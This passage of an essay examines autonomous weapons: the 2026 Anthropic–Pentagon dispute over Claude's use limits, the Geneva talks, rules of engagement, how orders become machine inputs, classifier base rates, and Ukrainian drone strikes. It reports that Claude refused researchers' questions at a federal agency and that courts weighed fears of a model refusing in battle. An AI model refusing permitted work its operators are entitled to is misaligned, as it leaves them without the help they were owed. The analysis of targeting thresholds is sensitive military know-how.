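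In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. For three months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

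Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors if it did not give way by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Alternatively, he said, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it, and the California judge later counted this contradiction against the government.

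Amodei replied in public on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The next day President Trump accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two statutes.

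Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the results conflict.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Outcome | largely for Anthropic | for the government, 2–1 |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its public criticism? | Yes | No, it acted because contract talks had failed |

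The California judge wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor, so Anthropic did not win a right to supply Claude on its own terms. She ruled that the government may not impose broad penalties on a company for criticising it, and that it had no real basis for believing Anthropic would sabotage its model.

The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority thought it was, because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms, and soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, believed the statute also required malicious intent. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court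 Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

The refusals are weaker evidence than they seem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says Anthropic had already resolved them. According to the California court's account of what seems to be the same incident, the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov.

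On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. The court had not ruled on the request by late November, and the designation remained in effect.

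Michael was still defending it on 20 November. He told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits would be much broader than the two restrictions in the court record.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites reports that US forces used Claude, within the Maven targeting system, to identify priority targets and help select munitions in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February. This would not necessarily have broken Anthropic's terms if people made the final decisions, so the dispute was about letting AI make those decisions, not about using AI to kill.

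### A government's limits or a supplier's

The California court found that Anthropic's two restrictions were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used Claude Gov. If an officer had connected the model to an armed drone, the contract would not have stopped the model from choosing targets. Its training might have made it refuse, and the D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that an army could reasonably fear an unexpected refusal.

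That is awkward for Scheutz's idea of a robot that refuses immoral orders. If an army didn't choose the robot's reasons for refusing and can't predict them, it has some cause to treat the robot as unreliable. The same refusal would be much easier to accept if the army had specified it.

The best case for letting the government decide begins with accountability, because it answers to voters and courts while a company answers to its owners. If each supplier set its own limits, an army with software from six companies would fight under six private moral codes, any of which could change with a new chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds the practical objection that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations that depend on it. A commander who plans a defence around a model needs to know that it will stay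 available throughout the operation.

Anthropic's best argument is about reliability. Engineers who build a model know more than its buyers about how it fails, and they can set limits on its use without taking over the buyer's operations, just as a manufacturer can rate a crane for five tonnes without running the building site. Amodei made this point in a January email, writing that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models and were not meant to second-guess how the department conducts operations.

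"Any lawful use" is also a weak safeguard where the law sets no clear standard, such as for how sure a robot must be of its target. And the Pentagon can waive its own review, so a supplier's condition might be the only firm limit. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials told the D.C. Circuit no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation.

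The crane argument covers only part of Anthropic's position. The company also told the department that removing the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". If tests showed that Claude could pick targets more accurately than soldiers, the argument from reliability would disappear, leaving the one from values. On values, the government has the better claim to decide what its own forces do. But that does not entitle it to a particular company's product, and Thayer himself accepts that a company may decline the government's business.

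The two sides therefore agree on more than their public statements suggest. Both accept that the government makes military decisions, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. They disagree over whether a company that wants to remain a supplier may attach conditions, and over what the government may do to a company that does. An army can at least plan around conditions in a signed contract, but not around limits that engineers train into a model without telling the buyer or that a supplier adds during an operation.

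Neither arrangement gives any say to the driver at the checkpoint.

### What other governments say

China has said it would ban some autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it described "unacceptable" weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout the task, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all of these features to count, the ban would restrict armies very little, since few commanders would want a weapon they could never stop.

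Russia has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is enough. The British government's 2022 policy rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", this leaves the amount of human control to be decided case by case. At the time, Britain also preferred existing law to a new treaty.

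Brazil, by contrast, is one of at least 50 states, along with Mexico, Ireland, Italy, France and Germany, that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules in 2026, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*.

These policies are about control, and none of the four governments requires weapons to reason morally. A British or Chinese commander could add an ethical governor or leave it out without contradicting their government's stated policy.

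### The Geneva talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a text. They agreed to ban blinding lasers, but states that were tired of waiting for agreement on landmines wrote a separate treaty outside the convention.

An expert group worked for several years on elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. Its 2025 drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", partly through limits on a weapon's targets and on the time and area in which it could operate. The group agreed a set of elements in September 2026. That November, the convention's members met for five days at their five-yearly review conference to decide what to do next.

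The UN General Assembly had been pressing them for some time. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in its First Committee, which handles disarmament, calling for negotiations on an instrument. These votes are not binding, and even a large majority cannot overrule an objection in Geneva.

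The participants wanted quite different things, as WGCU and Anews report:

| | Legal force | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General António Guterres | binding treaty | finished by the end of 2026 |
| At least 50 states, including Brazil and Germany | binding rules | strict deadline |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | binding treaty | negotiations to start at once |
| United States | non-binding guidelines | five years |
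| Russia and Israel | no binding rules | none reported |
| Outcome on 21 November 2026 | left open | two years |

Under the new mandate, the expert group will develop an instrument by 2028 and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thorneycroft, and the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

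Supporters of a treaty got a much shorter timetable than Washington had proposed, and opponents kept the option of an instrument that binds nobody. That option is probably worth more than the shorter timetable, because in 2028 the United States, Russia or Israel could still refuse a binding protocol. Supporters would then have to accept guidelines or go outside the convention, as happened with landmines. A treaty without the main military powers would not directly bind the armies most likely to use these weapons, some of which are already in use in Ukraine.

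The published proposals would neither require nor forbid engineers to encode ethics in a weapon. The expert group's 2025 drafts give people the duty to judge, and a commander would not meet that duty simply by installing software that checks the rules.

A treaty could still affect such software indirectly. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A weapon that learned its norms from the people around it might be banned as unpredictable, because its makers could not know in advance what it would learn. A weapon with fixed rules, like Arkin's, would be more likely to count as predictable. But if it could fire on people, it would still be banned even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers, because part of the case for banning such weapons is that a machine should not decide to kill a person at all.

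Under the weaker version that Washington prefers, the checkpoint robot could remain in service. Its owner would still write its rules of engagement and decide how long it should wait before firing on a car that speeds up.

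## Rules of engagement in conflict zones

An armed robot would work from day to day under rules of engagement, whatever governments agree in Geneva. Most real rules of engagement are secret, but two public documents show how armies write them. One is the American standing rules of engagement, an instruction from 2005 that the Department of Defense (2023) released with many passages blacked out. The other, *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), is for any country to use. It contains a long menu of numbered rules, with blanks for details such as the area or the type of target.

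### How the rules are made

Law, policy and the needs of the mission shape the rules of engagement. The law sets the outer limit. Policy often narrows the rules, because a government may accept less civilian harm than the law allows, or may not want its soldiers to do police work. The mission determines which permissions the troops need. For example, a unit that has to keep a road open needs authority to move people who block it.

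The *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, a reference book for American military lawyers, lists three purposes for rules of engagement. They pass guidance on force from the president and the defense secretary down to units in the field, control the change from peace to combat, and help staff officers plan. The guidance matters most when a unit can't reach its headquarters, which is also when an autonomous machine would be most useful to an army.

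American forces abroad start with the standing rules of engagement. For each operation, commanders add "supplemental measures", which are numbered according to who may approve them. The defense secretary approves measures 001 to 099, and the combatant commanders, the generals and admirals directly below him, approve 100 to 199. Lower commanders can use the rest unless a superior has withheld them. In one sample message, a task force in an area with a lot of crime requests measure 110, permission to use pepper spray and other riot control agents. Commanders at every level may tighten the rules they receive but not loosen them.

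Another pair of sample messages shows how quickly a rule can go out of date. In a fictional border war between Purple and Yellow, the first message requires American ships to stay at least 50 nautical miles from both coasts. When the fighting dies down, a second message lifts that limit and orders the ships to keep the forces of a third country, Orange, in sight. An uncrewed ship still following the first message might stay too far out to watch them.

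A commander can also retain a rule, keeping it dormant until he or she activates it for a particular case, period or area. Retained rules suit machines well because engineers can program each one as a switch that only an authenticated message turns on.

The two documents set different defaults for actions that no rule covers, and an engineer has to know which one to program. Under the American standing rules, commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a rule restricts it or requires approval. Cole and colleagues instead require a permitting rule for anything beyond self-defence.

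Human troops never see most of the rules of engagement. They get a short version, often on a pocket card, and rely on training and common sense for the rest, whereas a machine has only what engineers have put into it.

### Who someone is, and what they do

Status is one of the two main grounds for firing under rules of engagement. Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, American troops may attack its members without waiting for them to do anything threatening, so an enemy soldier asleep in a truck is a target.

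The other ground for using force is conduct, which the American rules divide into hostile acts and hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that the rules designate. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these. Using force to obstruct the mission is also a hostile act, and threatening to do so is hostile intent. Troops judge whether force is imminent from everything they know at the time, and "imminent" "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".

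Cole and colleagues look for both capability and intention. Their signs of hostile intent include aiming a weapon, moving as if to attack, coming within firing range and ignoring warnings. But they write that no checklist can settle whether someone has hostile intent, and the American rules contain the same warning. This is awkward for engineers, who can give the checkpoint robot a list of signs or train it on examples, but can't tell it to use its best judgment as a commander would tell a sergeant. A car that comes close and ignores the siren shows two of the signs, even if its driver is deaf and its brakes have failed.

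Troops who have time can test a person's intentions by calling out, flashing a light, lowering a barrier or firing a warning shot. A robot could do the same and wait longer than a frightened soldier for a response. But if it shouts a warning in a language a driver doesn't speak, his failure to respond counts as evidence against him even though the robot helped cause it.

A robot's equipment also affects how soon it may use lethal force. Cole and colleagues list the usual steps in order of severity: presence, warnings, soft and then hard physical pressure, non-lethal weapons such as batons, and finally firearms. Troops may use force in self-defence only if gentler methods have failed, are unavailable or would not be enough. A robot with only a siren and a machine gun will run out of gentler methods much sooner than a soldier under the same rule.

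Self-defence rules also need rethinking when the machine is alone, since it has no life to protect. Under the Sanremo menu, a government decides separately whether to prohibit force in defence of equipment, allow only non-deadly force, or allow deadly force. Another rule permits deadly force if losing the equipment would put people in imminent danger. If a man attacks the checkpoint robot with an axe, the right response may therefore depend on whether losing the robot would endanger soldiers sleeping behind it.

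### Three theatres

The table shows rules that a headquarters might choose for three kinds of operation. The rules follow the options in the Sanremo menu but do not come from any real mission.

| | Open naval combat | Counterinsurgency in a town | UN peacekeeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ground for firing | status: warships of a declared enemy | conduct: a hostile act or hostile intent | conduct: self-defence, and defence of people the mandate protects |
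| Area | a stretch of sea, excluding neutral waters | streets where civilians live | places the mandate and the host government allow |
| Identification | radar, sound and radio signals, with sight where possible | sight, backed by other sources | sight and conversation |
| Warning before force | not required against the declared enemy | whenever time allows | whenever time allows |
| What a machine must recognise | the type and nationality of a ship, neutral and hospital ships, and a crew that has given up | a weapon, what its holder intends, and when the threat has ended | who is protected, who threatens them, and what might stop it without killing |

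Naval combat is the easiest of the three for a machine, provided the water is open. Warships are large and relatively few, and navies already keep records of how they look and sound. The Sanremo rules on identification are nearly in a form that a computer could use. A headquarters can require visual identification plus a chosen number of other methods from a list that includes thermal imaging, underwater sound, magnetic signature and intercepted radio signals. In a narrow strait full of fishing boats, where the enemy uses small craft, the machine would face many of the same problems as in a town.

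Before firing, American infantry in Afghanistan had to see a hostile act or hostile intent, or positively identify the target. Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers there, describes these judgments in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Someone at an upstairs window may be hanging out washing or getting ready to shoot. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close fighting on the ground.

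A machine can detect a crouching shape fairly reliably. But a rule based on conduct depends on why a child is crouching, and the best evidence may be something that happened earlier, such as a ball rolling into a ditch. A rule based on status, such as one that permits attacks on enemy warships, doesn't require the machine to determine why a destroyer is turning.

Peacekeepers' authority to use force depends on their mandate, usually a UN Security Council resolution. Cole and colleagues tell drafters to check whether the mandate authorises "all necessary means" or limits force to self-defence, which may include defending designated people. Their menu of rules on protecting others varies widely. If a peacekeeping robot detects men in mismatched uniforms dragging a man out of his house, one rule may require it to stay out, another may let it block their way, and a third may let it shoot. Before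 applying any of these rules, the robot has to determine whether the man belongs to the protected group and whether the others are militia or local police making an arrest.

Lin and colleagues were hopeful about robot peacekeepers because machines would not loot, taunt or assault the people they were meant to protect. They also recognised that residents might resent machines patrolling their streets, and suggested making the robots look friendly. This might reduce fear, but it would not improve the robots' ability to tell an arrest from a kidnapping.

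### From a written rule to machine input

Engineers have to turn each written rule into something the software can check. For example, a hypothetical order for an armed drone might read, "Until 05:00, you may attack enemy armoured vehicles east of the river, once you have identified them by sight and by thermal imaging. The brigade commander retains authority over any attack that may harm civilians." Engineers might turn this order into the following inputs.

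| Part of the order | What the machine stores | What the machine may miss |
|---|---|---|
| "until 05:00" | a time window | a ceasefire that starts at 03:00 |
| "east of the river" | a permitted area, drawn as map coordinates | an error in its own position near the bank |
| "enemy armoured vehicles" | a target profile of size, tracks, turret and engine heat | a vehicle of the same model that an ally has captured |
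| "identified by sight and by thermal imaging" | a confidence threshold, such as 95 per cent from each camera | a heated decoy |
| "the brigade commander retains…" | a request to a human if anyone appears within 150 metres | a family in a cellar |

A target profile is the set of sensor features that a weapon uses to identify a target. It changes the meaning of the order more than the other inputs do, because the order refers to the enemy, while the profile describes only a kind of vehicle. This difference matters a great deal if both sides drive the same Soviet-era tank, though it may not matter in the first hours of a war between armies with different tanks.

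The time window and the area are easier to program, and Directive 3000.09 already calls for designs that keep an attack within the time and area the commander intended. The request to a human is simple to program but hard to rely on, because the enemy can jam the radio link, and jamming is one of the main reasons for making a drone autonomous. The engineer must decide what the drone does if nobody answers. If it holds fire, jamming protects the enemy's tanks whenever a person is near them. If it attacks anyway, it makes a decision that the commander had kept for himself.

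Cole and colleagues' 11-step checklist for human planners shows how much of the work a machine could do. It could check whether it has authority to attack and whether the target is on a no-strike list. The next two steps are harder because they require judging whether the target contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and whether destroying it now would give a definite advantage. A staff officer can judge both before launch for a tank in an advancing column, but those judgments may be wrong an hour later. The tenth step is to judge whether civilian harm would be excessive. The last step permits the attack but requires the attacker to keep watching and to reassess if anything changes.

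A commander can make excessive harm easier to judge by choosing a stricter rule than the law requires. The Sanremo options include forbidding any attack that would foreseeably harm civilians, or one likely to hurt children. A ban on any civilian harm is much simpler to program than a ban on excessive harm, although the machine still has to detect the civilians.

Lin and colleagues saw no special ethical concern in programming a mission's rules into a robot, as long as those rules stayed within the law of war. They thought a robot would refuse an unlawful rule more reliably than a soldier, but for that the law must be encoded separately from the mission's rules, as in Arkin's ethical governor. They underrate the choices that remain within the law. An engineer could set the distance for calling the brigade commander at 50 metres or at 150. Both may be lawful translations of the order, but one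 may kill people whom the other would not.

Rules can also conflict, and then the software needs weights. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, try to calculate the weights automatically from computer simulations. Their simulated weapon has a "force protection" score, which stands for the military advantage of attacking, and a "proportionality" score, which is higher when an attack is more acceptable. Force protection averages 15 in one scenario and 8 in the other, while proportionality averages 4 and 10 respectively. The method ranks the scenarios by how much they favour using the weapon.

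One formula gives force protection a weight of 0.54 and proportionality 0.46:

- first scenario: 0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × 4 = 9.94
- second scenario: 0.54 × 8 + 0.46 × 10 = 8.92

Another formula, which also uses an expert's prior judgment, gives weights of 0.07 and 0.93. The totals become 4.77 and 9.86, so the order reverses. Akay and colleagues conclude that human judgment should go into the weights before the simulations begin. They also suggest that an autonomous weapon could use the method to decide whether to fire.

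That suggestion is worrying because the weights depend on how much the scores vary rather than how much they matter. Akay and colleagues reason that casualties should count for less if they stay high in every scenario, since they then don't help to choose between options. This makes some sense for ranking tests. But in a besieged town where every possible attack would kill civilians, it would give their deaths less weight, when the right answer may be not to attack. Akay and colleagues rely on the commander to approve the range of each score beforehand, so protecting civilians would depend on how well the commander had done that.

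### The same threshold in two places

The simulated weapon's example rules also cover a case in which enemy armoured vehicles are approaching a patrol and no sensor or intelligence report shows any civilians nearby. In this case, the weapon's classifier, the software that sorts camera images into targets and non-targets, must have had an overall accuracy of at least 88 per cent in earlier tests. This minimum does not apply to the classifier's confidence about any one target.

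Suppose an army kept the 88 per cent rule and applied it to people. This illustration assumes that the classifier correctly flags 88 per cent of combatants (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 88 per cent of civilians (its specificity). Akay and colleagues do not make this assumption, but it gives an overall accuracy of 88 per cent wherever the weapon is used. Suppose also that the weapon classifies 1,000 people in each of two places.

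| | Front line, 60% combatants | Town, 5% combatants |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants present | 600 | 50 |
| Combatants flagged (88%) | 528 | 44 |
| Civilians present | 400 | 950 |
| Civilians flagged (12%) | 48 | 114 |
| Share of flagged people who are combatants | 528 of 576, or 92% | 44 of 158, or 28% |

About one in 12 people flagged on the front line is a civilian, compared with almost three in four in the town. The software is equally accurate in both places. It flags nearly all combatants and only a small share of civilians, but the town has so many more civilians that those it flags outnumber the combatants. A commander who moved the weapon from the front line to the town and kept the same rule would be giving civilians far less protection.

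The result doesn't depend much on the assumption. Akay and colleagues also give separate figures for the classifier, 75 per cent for finding targets and 92 per cent for correctly recognising non-targets, which make the shares about 93 and 33 per cent.

To make the town as safe as the front line by this measure, the classifier would have to wrongly flag about 0.4 per cent of civilians instead of 12 per cent. Engineers could also base the threshold on the probability that a flagged person is a combatant, given the local population. That rule is better, but it requires an estimate of the share of people in the street who are combatants, which nobody knows exactly and which changes, for example, when the market opens.

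Several checks would help if they were independent. In the town, two independent flags for the same person would raise the chance that he is a combatant from 28 to 74 per cent, and three would raise it to 95 per cent. But two cameras looking at the same man in the same poor light are likely to make the same mistake.

### Judgment under fire

Ramos's experience shows that people have this problem too. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, in eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and getting closer. His snipers saw movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos trusted his men and authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

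Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them. He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. He argues that a human should stay in charge because AI calculates probabilities from patterns and does not understand what it sees.

The story supports the first part of his conclusion better than the second. An experienced leader with three sources of evidence made a serious mistake, and a machine might have done better or worse. If it had treated the same three sources as independent, it might well have reported very high confidence. Afterwards, Ramos could tell his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. No machine can do that, but that concerns who should answer for a mistake rather than who makes fewer mistakes.

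### Weapons already in use

Two cases from the war in Ukraine show how little the public knows about the rules inside such weapons. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Zaporizhzhia region. Outlook India (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the strike. Human operators directed the drone towards the station, and onboard software then selected a specific target, apparently by visual recognition. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer, and believed the target was the propane tanks. Russia has not publicly confirmed any of this.

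Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, adds that the drone had no link to a human operator. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. In his account, people programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks, so they chose a category of target but not the victims.

If that is right, the drone killed people because it hit something on the way to its target, not because it mistook a person for a soldier. The recognition software may have worked, and a higher confidence threshold for propane tanks would not have prevented the deaths. Software that recognises a propane tank also cannot establish that one at a petrol station is a military objective. Someone had to judge that before launch.

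In the other, older case, Ukraine tested a swarm of ten autonomous drones against Russian soldiers in a field near Bakhmut, about two years before the Geneva conference of November 2026. At least two soldiers died. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, citing New Scientist, thinks they were probably the first people killed by fully autonomous drones. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets, and said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

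| Input | Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Near Bakhmut, about 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted area | operators directed the drone to a petrol station | operators selected an area |
| Time window | not public | not public |
| Target profile | apparently the appearance of propane tanks | AI identified targets, but the features are not public |
| Confidence threshold | not public | not public |
| Request to a human | impossible without a link | no human intervention in targeting |
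| Check for civilians, surrender or wounds | not public | not public |

Kokhanovskyy's remark suggests that near Bakhmut the choice of area largely determined what was attacked. But the remark is a manufacturer's description of its product, not a technical account, and the software may have had limits that he did not mention. Relying on the choice of area can be lawful in a field where only enemy soldiers are present, but it would be indefensible in a town. The approach resembles the Sanremo rule that permits attacks on a declared hostile force in a specified area.

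### Surrender and wounds after launch

An enemy soldier can stop being a lawful target in a second. The law protects anyone who clearly shows that they want to surrender, or whose wounds leave them unable to fight, as long as they don't then attack or try to escape. Lawyers call such people *hors de combat*, "out of the fight". Cole and colleagues attach this limit to their rules on attacking hostile forces, so declaring a force hostile doesn't override it. So even where a person's status alone permits an attack, the machine needs to watch for signs of surrender or disabling wounds.

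Wounds are hard for an autonomous weapon to recognise because they may barely change the target profile, the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. A soldier with a stomach wound is still warm, shaped like a person and in uniform. He may be lying motionless, but a sniper may be too. An infantryman who is unsure can sometimes move closer to look, although this is dangerous. A drone that destroys itself when it attacks could also make a slow pass first, if its designers gave it the fuel and software to do so.

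Swarms make this worse. If the first of ten drones wounds a man in the selected area, and the software checks only for human shapes inside the boundary, the second drone will attack him when it arrives eight seconds later. The people who launched the swarm may have had the right to attack him when they launched it, but no one is watching when that right ends.

Surrender works only if the attacker recognises it. If a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands when a drone is 500 metres away and flying at 100 kilometres an hour, it will reach him in about 18 seconds. In that time the software must detect the gesture, interpret it and steer the drone away from him and anyone else it might hit. A remote pilot with a working video link might manage this. A jammed drone has only the software its makers installed, and the soldier can't know whether it recognises raised hands, a white cloth or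 neither.

Suppose that engineers install a surrender detector with the same 88 per cent accuracy as before, and that one in every 100 targets is trying to surrender. In 1,000 attacks, the detector would correctly stop about 9 of the 10 against surrendering targets, but it would also stop about 119 lawful attacks. The law gives a clear reason to accept those wasted flights, since the alternative is to kill people who have given up. But a commander who loses 119 attacks may want a less sensitive detector, especially if enemy soldiers fake surrender as they might fake a red cross.

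Even if a drone could detect every surrender, its operators would still have to decide what happens next. A patrol that accepts a soldier's surrender can disarm him and take him prisoner. If a drone flies away instead, he may pick up his rifle again, or his own officers may punish him for giving up. At sea, a crew may abandon ship while a torpedo is already on its way. Under the American standing rules, commanders are to rescue shipwrecked foreigners, but an uncrewed vessel may have no room for them and no one on board to pull them out of the water.

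## Disaster response at home

In a war, soldiers may fire on people because of their status or their conduct. When soldiers arrive in a flooded American town, nobody has declared any group a hostile force, so no one is a lawful target merely for belonging to one. Conduct can still justify force, but the test is much stricter than in combat. Most of the work is rescue, so a military robot there would have to choose whom to help more often than whom to harm.

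### The law-enforcement standard

A United Nations congress adopted the best-known statement of this standard, the *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials*, in Havana in 1990. The principles are not a treaty. They cover soldiers who exercise police powers as well as police. An officer may fire at a person only to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or a few similarly grave dangers, and only if less extreme means will not work. Intentional killing must be "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Officers must normally give a warning and allow time to respond to it, and they must get medical help to anyone they wound. All of these rules still apply during a public emergency.

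American courts reached a similar rule through the Constitution's ban on unreasonable seizures. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), a Memphis police officer had shot an unarmed 15-year-old who was climbing a fence after a burglary. The Supreme Court held that police may not kill a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to believe he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. *Graham v. Connor* (1989) set the general test of whether the force was reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene, with some allowance for split-second decisions. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), an officer had jumped onto the sill of a moving car and shot the driver about two seconds later. The Court ruled that judges must consider the whole encounter, not just the moment of danger.

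Troops at war may attack an enemy soldier asleep in his truck, but police who find a burglar asleep in a stolen truck must arrest him.

Engineers would therefore have to change what the checkpoint robot estimates, not just raise its confidence threshold, before using it at home. In the war zone, its software might estimate how likely a man is to be a fighter, but at home it would have to estimate whether he is about to kill or badly hurt someone, whether anything gentler would stop him, and whether there is time to warn him. Even a 99 per cent probability that he belongs to an armed gang would not be enough to justify deadly force. The allowance for split-second decisions also suits a robot poorly, because the robot can let the car hit it. If the robot had rolled into the car's path, a court that followed *Barnes* would probably count that against the people who sent it.

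American troops on home duty follow standing rules for the use of force, set out in the same 2005 instruction as the standing rules of engagement. Force is a last resort, and soldiers must use no more than they need. They may use deadly force mainly against an imminent threat of death or serious harm, but also to protect some property, such as explosives that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The rules generally forbid warning shots on American soil, so the robot would lose a way to test a driver's intentions that it may have had abroad.

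### What federal troops may do

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the federal armed forces to "execute the laws", unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. Federal troops may fill sandbags, fly helicopters and treat the injured, but they generally may not arrest or search people. The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets a president order troops to enforce the law.

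The Posse Comitatus Act does not apply to the National Guard while a governor commands it, even if the federal government pays, but it does apply if the president takes command. Using a Guard robot to stop cars at a flooded bridge could therefore become unlawful when command changes, even if its software stays the same, so its engineers would have to include the chain of command among its inputs.

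Even a lawful deployment can go wrong because soldiers and police use the same words differently. During the 1992 Los Angeles riots, after President George H. W. Bush had invoked the Insurrection Act, Marines went with police to a house in Compton where someone had fired a shotgun through the door. An officer shouted "cover me", which police use to ask colleagues to be ready to shoot if necessary, but Marines use to ask for gunfire that keeps an enemy from shooting back. The Marines fired more than 200 rounds into the house. The family inside escaped unhurt. A robot that had learned spoken commands from combat units could make the same mistake.

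Military help in a disaster normally begins with a request, under a procedure called Defense Support of Civil Authorities. A state that can't cope asks the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which may pass the task to the Department of Defense. Officials there assess the request's legality, cost, risk, appropriateness, effect on the forces' readiness, and "lethality", the chance that troops will use lethal force or face it. If lives are at risk and there is no time for this process, a local commander can respond directly to a request from civil authorities, but must review the decision within 72 hours. This authority does not let the commander compel civilians to do anything, so a rescue robot could search an unsafe house but couldn't force a family to leave.

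### Military drones and robots over American towns

The department's 2010 directive on civil support required the defense secretary to personally approve the use of military drones in such operations, and prohibited armed ones. A 2015 policy memo allowed armed drones in the United States only for training, exercises and tests. It also barred military drones from watching specific Americans unless the law permitted it and the secretary approved. Its 2018 replacement let senior commanders approve some unarmed flights, such as search and rescue, because people could die while commanders waited for the secretary's approval.

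These limits cover aircraft. The main restraints on an armed ground robot at home would be the rules for the use of force and the senior review in Directive 3000.09. The aircraft limits also don't bind civilian agencies. In 2016 Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives attached to a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot. In June 2025 Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, flew Predator drones over Los Angeles in support of immigration officers.

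Lucas pointed out in *Automated warfare* that ethicists had paid very little attention, beyond privacy concerns, to military robots brought home from war for domestic jobs. He lists disaster relief alongside border security, stopping drug smuggling and immigration control. The grouping makes sense from an engineering standpoint, since one drone with a thermal camera can do all four, but it matters a great deal to someone stranded on a roof in a flood whether the drone is looking for survivors or for people without papers.

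### The deployments of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, after protests against immigration raids, President Trump took command of about 4,000 members of the California National Guard and sent 700 Marines to Los Angeles. Their official task was to protect federal buildings and staff. On 2 September, Judge Charles Breyer ruled that the government had broken the Posse Comitatus Act, because troops had set up perimeters and traffic blockades and helped with crowd control. Commanders had told the troops that a "constitutional exception" allowed this when it protected federal property and personnel. Breyer found no such exception and barred the troops in California from policing, but an appeals court put his order on hold.

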